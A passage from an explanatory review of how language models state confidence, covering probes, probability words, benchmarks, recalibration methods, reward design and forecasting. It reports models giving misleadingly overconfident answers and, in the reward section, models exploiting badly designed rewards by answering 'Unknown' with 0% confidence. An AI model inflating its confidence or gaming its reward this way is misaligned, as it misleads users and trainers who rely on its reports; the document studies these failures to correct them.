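Accuracy and stated confidence can be related even if their directions are perpendicular. Suppose one activation tracks the number of words in a question and another tracks the number of letters. A probe that uses only the first is perpendicular to one that uses only the second, but their outputs rise and fall together. A different way of finding the directions also gave a different result. Miao and Ungar subtracted the average activations for low-confidence cases from those for high-confidence cases, then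 did the same for accuracy. When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine between these two directions reached 0.26.

When Miao and Ungar prompted the model both to rate its confidence and to solve the problem, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. They attribute this to reasoning that disrupts the confidence signal. That explanation is doubtful, because they told the model to give its rating first and took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The instruction to solve the problem may have been enough to change the activations.

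Adding a multiple of the confidence direction to the activations of the Llama base model raised its average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to as high as 86%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18%. Directions taken from the base models also changed the confidence that the instruction-tuned versions stated. When the researchers used the accuracy probe to choose how much to adjust the stated confidence on each question, the calibration error fell from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama, from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen.

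Miao and Ungar conclude that the models know how likely they are to be right but fail to report it. The results show that the activations contain usable information that the stated numbers don't reflect. But the probe learned to extract that information by training on questions for which the researchers had already measured accuracy, and the models need not have learned the same connection. The probe might also rely on signs that a question is hard, such as its topic, which would help it predict failure without detecting a particular mistake.

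*LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, by Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), gives a reason to doubt that models have a general sense of their own errors. They trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The trained confidence tracked accuracy on questions similar to the training data, but in other subjects it instead tracked how consistently the model would pick the same option. The models learned to track consistency earlier in training than accuracy.

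Consistency is a useful guide to whether an answer is correct when a model's wrong answers vary from run to run. It fails when a model repeats the same misconception every time, as the Olmo 3 models often did on TruthfulQA. A model's confidence may therefore reflect how much its answers vary without revealing the errors it makes consistently.

### What models and people mean by "likely"

When chatbots express uncertainty, they usually do it in words, but often they don't express it at all. Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from excerpts. It was wrong 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses. Ulmer and colleagues also analyzed five commercial models themselves. Some tended to sound confident when they were right and hedge when they were wrong, while others tended to sound more certain when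 they were wrong.

Even an appropriate hedge can mislead a reader who takes the word to mean a different probability. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of 11 probability expressions, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people.

The models ranked the words in the same order as people did, and their values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" were close to people's. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. People also disagree with one another about this word. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which it referred to probabilities from 17% to 89%.

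The models also gave higher numbers than people did to both positive and negative expressions. The numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to 85 for people and about 96 for the models. The gap seemed about two points larger for negative expressions, but Petridis and colleagues don't consider that difference established.

If models use these words as they define them, readers will tend to infer lower probabilities than the models assign. This would offset some of a model's overconfidence when it writes that its answer is "likely" to be right, but it may leave readers too reassured when the model writes that side effects are "unlikely". The experiment tested isolated words, so it doesn't show how models choose words in a real answer.

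To check whether the models used probability words consistently, the researchers gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and later asked what number that word meant. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points on average and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. Four models, all of them small, were off by more than 26 points, which is worse than the 25 points expected from always answering 50. When one of those four uses a phrase such as "very likely", readers can infer little about any underlying number.

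Tian and colleagues had models express their confidence by choosing from a list of phrases running from "almost certain" to "almost no chance", and converted the phrases to probabilities using a survey of 123 people. On science questions, GPT-4 had a calibration error of 0.148. When they instead converted each phrase to the share of GPT-4's answers that had been right when it used that phrase, the error fell to 0.028 on new questions. GPT-4's choice of phrase was informative, but a reader who interpreted the phrases as the survey respondents did would have misjudged its accuracy.

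### Results for newer models

By 2026, models differed widely in how much they overstated their confidence. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (Ghosh and Panday, 2026) tested four models on four sets of questions in 24,000 trials. One of them, Kimi K2, was right 23.3% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.726. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 96%.

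*ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked models four-option questions and had them give a whole-number probability that their answer was correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model, at 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 was better calibrated, with a smoothed expected calibration error of 0.059 compared with Gemini's 0.115. The stated confidence of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, was almost unrelated to its accuracy.

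These were multiple-choice questions with known answers. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra a much harder test. The model picked 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. It gave a probability of success for each. The researchers excluded 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87.

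The AUROC was 0.714, so a conjecture the model settled had a higher stated probability than one it didn't about 71% of the time. That is well above chance, even though the model had already left out the problems it considered unpromising. But the AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities. If the model had stated twice the chance of failure for every conjecture, turning 90% into 80% and 70% into 40%, the AUROC would have been the same.

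Comparable studies of the models released in autumn 2026 don't seem to be available yet. The testing firm Artificial Analysis published guessing rates in October and November 2026, but these measure how often a model answers when it should have declined, not whether it overstates its confidence. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first answers all 100 and states 60% confidence every time. It guesses on all 40 questions it doesn't know, but it is perfectly calibrated. The second declines 36 of those 40 and answers the other 64 questions with 100% confidence. It guesses on only 10% of the questions it doesn't know, but it is overconfident, because just under 94% of its answers are right.

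## When can a model's stated probability be used, and how can it be corrected?

Suppose an action gains 1 if an event happens and loses 10 if it doesn't. If the event has probability p, the action is worth p − 10(1 − p) on average. At a stated probability of 0.97 it seems worth +0.67, but if the true probability is 0.8, it is worth −1.2. The action is worth taking only when the probability is above 10/11, or about 0.91, so the error would lead someone to take it when they shouldn't. If the possible loss were 1 instead of 10, the action would be worth taking at any probability above 0.5, and the same error wouldn't change the decision.

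### When the order is enough

Some decisions depend only on the order of the probabilities. An editor with time to check 20 of 200 machine-written summaries can pick the 20 with the lowest stated confidence, even if the stated values are inaccurate. Consistent sharpening preserves this order, but rounding can erase it among high probabilities. A temperature of 0.4 pushes both 0.95 and 0.97 above 0.999, so a model that writes whole percentages would give 100% for both.

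A model's stated probabilities can help rank problems by how likely it is to solve them, even when they are too inaccurate to use as probabilities. Khaitan and colleagues report an extreme case, in which ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra attempted 87 open conjectures. Its stated chances of success averaged 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by stating 50% every time. Yet it solved four of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least 0.75 (24%), and only five of the other 70 (7%).

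A mathematician with time for 17 conjectures would therefore have done better by following the model's order. But the evidence for this is weak. A random order would put at least four of the nine successes in the top 17 about 7% of the time, and some of the nine shared a method of proof, so they weren't independent.

### Recalibrating on past cases

When a decision depends on a model's stated probability, the simplest remedy is to compare its past probabilities with what happened and fit a correction. The correction can be a single temperature, like the 2.5 that largely corrected the overconfidence of Kadavath and colleagues' RLHF model. In the invented example below, a model has made 100 forecasts at each of four stated probabilities. A temperature of about 2 gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on these outcomes.

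| Stated probability | Forecasts that came true, out of 100 | Corrected probability (T = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 61 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 74 | 0.75 |
| 0.97 | 86 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 90 | 0.91 |

An action that risks 10 to gain 1 needs odds of at least 10:1. Forecasts of 0.97 and 0.99 both meet that threshold before correction. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, so a stated 0.99, or 99:1, becomes about 9.95:1, which is just too low, and 0.97 falls further below the threshold. Such a correction can overfit a small sample, so anyone using one should test it on cases that weren't used to fit it.

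Temperature can only move probabilities towards or away from 0.5. It can't repair the conjecture forecasts, which were all at least 0.5 when the success rate was 10%. Platt scaling, a standard alternative, adds a shift:

corrected log odds = a × stated log odds + b.

With a = 1 and b = −2.8, the average forecast for the conjectures would match the observed rate. A stated probability of 0.525 would become 0.06, and 0.825 would become 0.22. These values come from the same nine successes, so testing the correction would require new conjectures.

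The shift can also make stated probabilities too low. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models the results of published biology experiments and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. Half the hypotheses were true. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked them fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752, but stated probabilities that were too low. Their Brier scores were not significantly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 0.5. Adding a constant to the log odds can correct a shift that temperature can't. For example, if hypotheses rated 0.3 are true half the time and those rated 0.5 are true 70% of the time, adding 0.85 to the log odds corrects both ratings, but no single temperature does.

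Isotonic regression, a still more flexible method, fits any curve that never falls as the stated probability rises. It could map a learned bias of 0.82 back to 0.7 and one of 0.97 back to 0.8, which no single temperature can do for the Coins models. However, it needs more past cases, and a curve fitted to two coins would be little help in correcting a third whose true rate was 0.9.

Recalibration also adds no knowledge. Platt scaling brought the biology forecasts close to the calibration of a model trained for the task, but it left their AUROC unchanged, because it doesn't reorder the hypotheses.

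### When the distortion changes

A correction learned from one set of questions is reliable only if the model errs in the same way on the next set. Suppose that events with a stated probability of 0.9 happen 75% of the time in politics and 95% of the time in economic statistics. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the pooled rate will be 85%, and the fitted correction will change every 0.9 to 0.85. The corrected forecasts will look perfectly calibrated when pooled, but they will be 0.10 too high for politics and 0.10 too low for economic statistics.

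*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that its model tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a collection of economic data. Its proposed correction gives each source its own shift but uses the same slope for all of them. The shift can raise or lower all the forecasts from a source, but correcting forecasts that are too extreme in both directions would take a separate slope for that source. The method also needs a record of outcomes for each source. The paper warns that its tests may overstate how well the method works, because the data used for fitting could still include forecasts of the same question from other dates.

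Corrections also go out of date. Earlier work found that language models' forecasts were too close to 0.5, and corrected this by multiplying the log odds by √3, which raises 0.8 to 0.92. When *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the same factor to its own models' forecasts, the Brier score got 1.7% worse. The forecasts also became less coherent. For example, if a model gives an event 0.7 and its opposite 0.4, the correction raises their sum from 1.10 to 1.14, when it should be 1.

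A user also can't borrow a correction from another model that makes similar predictions. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four leading AI agents made similar predictions for the tournament's 104 matches but differed sharply in calibration. When Igoe and colleagues changed the prompt to tell the models to start from a prior probability of 0.5, calibration improved modestly and the ranking got worse, so a correction fitted to answers from one prompt may not suit answers from the other.

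### Training on confidence labels

Recalibration leaves the model unchanged. The alternative is to train the model to state more accurate probabilities, which Lin and colleagues first did in 2022 with supervised fine-tuning. They measured how often GPT-3 was right on each type of addition and subtraction problem, and used that percentage as the confidence label for every answer of that type. Some of these labels are wrong because problems of the same type can vary in difficulty. For example, if most two-digit multiplications are hard for the model, an easy one like "10 × 10 = 100" would also get a low confidence label.

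Lin and colleagues then tested the model on questions with several valid answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. Its Brier score was 0.220, better than the 0.341 for a constant confidence chosen on the training problems. On multiplication and division it scored 0.155, no better than the constant's 0.153. The model was underconfident on the questions with several answers because it had partly learned how hard the training problems were, and GPT-3 got a median of only 21% of those right, compared with 65% of the new questions. The researchers considered reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule more principled, but they used supervised training because it was easier to run through OpenAI's service.

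### Rewarding honest confidence

Let p be the probability that the model's answer is correct, c the confidence it states, and z the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A Brier reward pays −(c − z)². Its expected value is

−p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c²,

and the derivative with respect to c is 2(p − c). The derivative is positive when c is below p and negative when c is above it, so the model earns most by stating c = p. A reward for correctness alone pays z, with an expected value of p whatever c is. The derivative is zero, so nothing in the reward pushes an inflated number down.

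A Brier reward alone has a different flaw. At c = p its expected value is −p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of zero when p is zero. A model can therefore earn a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this by adding the two rewards, in a method called RLCR:

reward = z − (c − z)².

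The best confidence is still p, because the added term doesn't involve c. The expected reward at that confidence is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p. Suppose the model can choose between an answer with a 70% chance of being right and one with a 20% chance. With the Brier reward alone, the expected reward is −0.21 for the first and −0.16 for the second, so the worse answer scores higher. With the combined reward, the better answer scores higher, at 0.49 against 0.04.

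Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from several passages, after removing some of the passages. With a reward for correctness alone, the model got 63.0% right and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had claimed certainty every time. With the combined reward, accuracy was 62.1% and the calibration error fell to 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.46 with the correctness reward and 0.21 with the combined one. The improvement carried over to these sets, but the error remained much higher than on the kind of questions used in training.

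### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

If the Brier part of the reward counts twice as much as the correctness part, the expected reward at honest confidence is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5. On any question the model is more likely to get wrong than right, it would get a higher expected reward by giving up and stating 0%. Adding a logarithmic score to the correctness reward instead raises this threshold to about 0.65.

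*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models exploit this in practice. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B after training with different rewards, on questions similar to those Damani and colleagues used.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
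| Correctness + Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness + double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier or logarithmic alone | About 0% | About 0% | About 0% |

Doubling the Brier part of the reward reduced accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. Some models ended up answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence. The change barely hurt accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to nearly zero on another.

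Among the rewards that give no credit for wrong answers, rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfident models. Tan and colleagues also designed some rewards that punish overconfidence more and others that punish underconfidence more. All of them are highest when the model states its confidence honestly, so the asymmetry matters only when training stops short of the optimum. In most of their experiments, it shifted the remaining error in the intended direction. A developer whose users face large losses from overconfidence might prefer a reward that punishes it more. But with the most extreme reward of this kind, accuracy on the easy questions in one set of mathematics problems was 33%, compared with 53% for the correctness reward.

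### An algorithm that undoes the reward

Even a proper scoring rule can produce overconfidence if the training algorithm rescales the rewards. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trace a strong bias to this division.

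Suppose an event has a probability of 0.8, and the model samples two predictions, 0.80 and 0.97, under a logarithmic reward. The 0.97 prediction gets a slightly higher reward than 0.80 if the event happens and a much lower one if it doesn't. With only two answers in the group, the division turns any difference into +1 for the better answer and −1 for the worse one, so the size of the difference no longer matters. On average, 0.97 scores 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, so training favours it. Without the division, training would favour 0.80, which has an average loss of 0.500, compared with 0.726 for 0.97.

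In a simulation with known probabilities, GRPO drove every prediction to the highest or lowest value available. When Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene experiments, the calibration error was 0.29 with standard GRPO and at most 0.04 with three alternatives, one of which was GRPO without the division by the standard deviation of rewards. Accuracy was about the same with all four methods, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

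### When a model rarely states low confidence

Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers that a model writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, asked three open models for their confidence on mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and the models also stated high confidence in wrong answers.

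As with coin flips, the push towards each number is the probability that the model writes it times its advantage over the average reward. Suppose a model gets a question right 40% of the time, but writes "95%" in 99 runs out of 100 and "40%" in the remaining run. Under a Brier reward, the push towards "40%" is 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003. If the model wrote the two numbers equally often, the push would be 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.076, or 25 times as strong. "40%" has the higher expected reward in both cases, but training moves the model towards it very slowly in the first.

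The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning:

1. The model answers each training question 50 times.
2. Each response gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's own result, 1 or 0. If the success rate is 60%, correct responses get 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3, which still average 0.6.
3. The researchers draw equal numbers of responses for each target value, because 61% of the targets would otherwise be exactly 0 or 1.
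4. The model learns the target confidence from every response, but learns the reasoning and answers only from correct ones.

Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B with five reinforcement learning methods and 16 benchmarks. Eight benchmarks covered mathematics, the subject of the training data, and eight covered general questions. The table shows the average calibration error for one of the methods, RLCR, and for the comparison models.

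| Training | Mathematics | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.344 | 0.469 |
| Correctness reward | 0.315 | 0.515 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.142 | 0.255 |
| RLCR alone | 0.145 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.182 |

CalibSFT lowered the average error for all five methods on both groups of benchmarks, and average accuracy rose by more than one percentage point. Although the stated probabilities became more realistic on average, CalibSFT alone made them less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones on general questions, where the AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612. Adding reinforcement learning made up for this loss.

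Even the combined training left errors of 0.17 to 0.19 on general questions, about the size of the error in the decision at the start. The method also needs questions whose answers a program can check, and 50 attempts at each question.

Results on transfer were more encouraging for biology forecasts. Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B with a Brier reward and reduced its calibration error to 0.032. When they trained a related version on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, its calibration carried over but its ability to rank hypotheses did not. But this was a fairly easy test of calibration because half the hypotheses in every area were true, so a model that had learned to centre its forecasts on 0.5 would also be right on average in a new area.

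### Steering the stated number

A developer with access to a model's activations can change its stated confidence without retraining it. Miao and Ungar calibrate the output of their accuracy probe on separate questions, which gives a target confidence for each new question. They also measure how much each steering strength changes the model's stated confidence, then apply the strength that should produce the target for each question.

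This method reduced calibration error by a factor of 3 to 11 on mathematics problems, as described earlier. When the model solved the problem and stated its confidence in the same response, larger changes in stated confidence from steering came with lower accuracy. The researchers therefore ask for the confidence in a separate run, which requires more computation.

The test was also easier than ordinary use. It averaged 50 ratings per question and compared the average with the model's success rate over 50 attempts, so it doesn't show how well one rating describes one answer. The target depends only on the question, so a right and a wrong attempt at the same problem get the same confidence. Users of closed models can't apply the method. A developer who has trained the probe could display its estimate directly, but the main comparison doesn't include that option.

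### Forecasts with known outcomes

Forecasting is a demanding test of stated probabilities because nobody knows the outcome when the model answers, and the answer can be scored later. ForecastBench is an ongoing test of this kind. In an earlier comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. By July 2026 the gap had probably closed, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so this later comparison relies on statistical extrapolation.

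Some of these scores are weak evidence of a model's own estimates. On questions taken from prediction markets, ForecastBench gives entrants the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 entrants scored worse than that price and that none reliably beat it. An entrant could therefore score well by copying the price.

Direct contests with people also show a narrow gap. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, ten professional forecasters from the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the difference was 20 points. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so the choice of bots mattered more.

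These results are good evidence that an AI system can produce usable probabilities for real events. They are weaker evidence about the percentage a chatbot gives when asked, because forecasting systems often do more than ask a model for a number. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches the news, reconciles several forecasts of the same event and then applies a statistical correction to the result.

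Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers also still need to learn how the success declines on less traditional questions, such as how one party's election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Such forecasts are hard to recalibrate because they can't be scored if the party loses, and if it wins, nobody observes what the market would have done otherwise.
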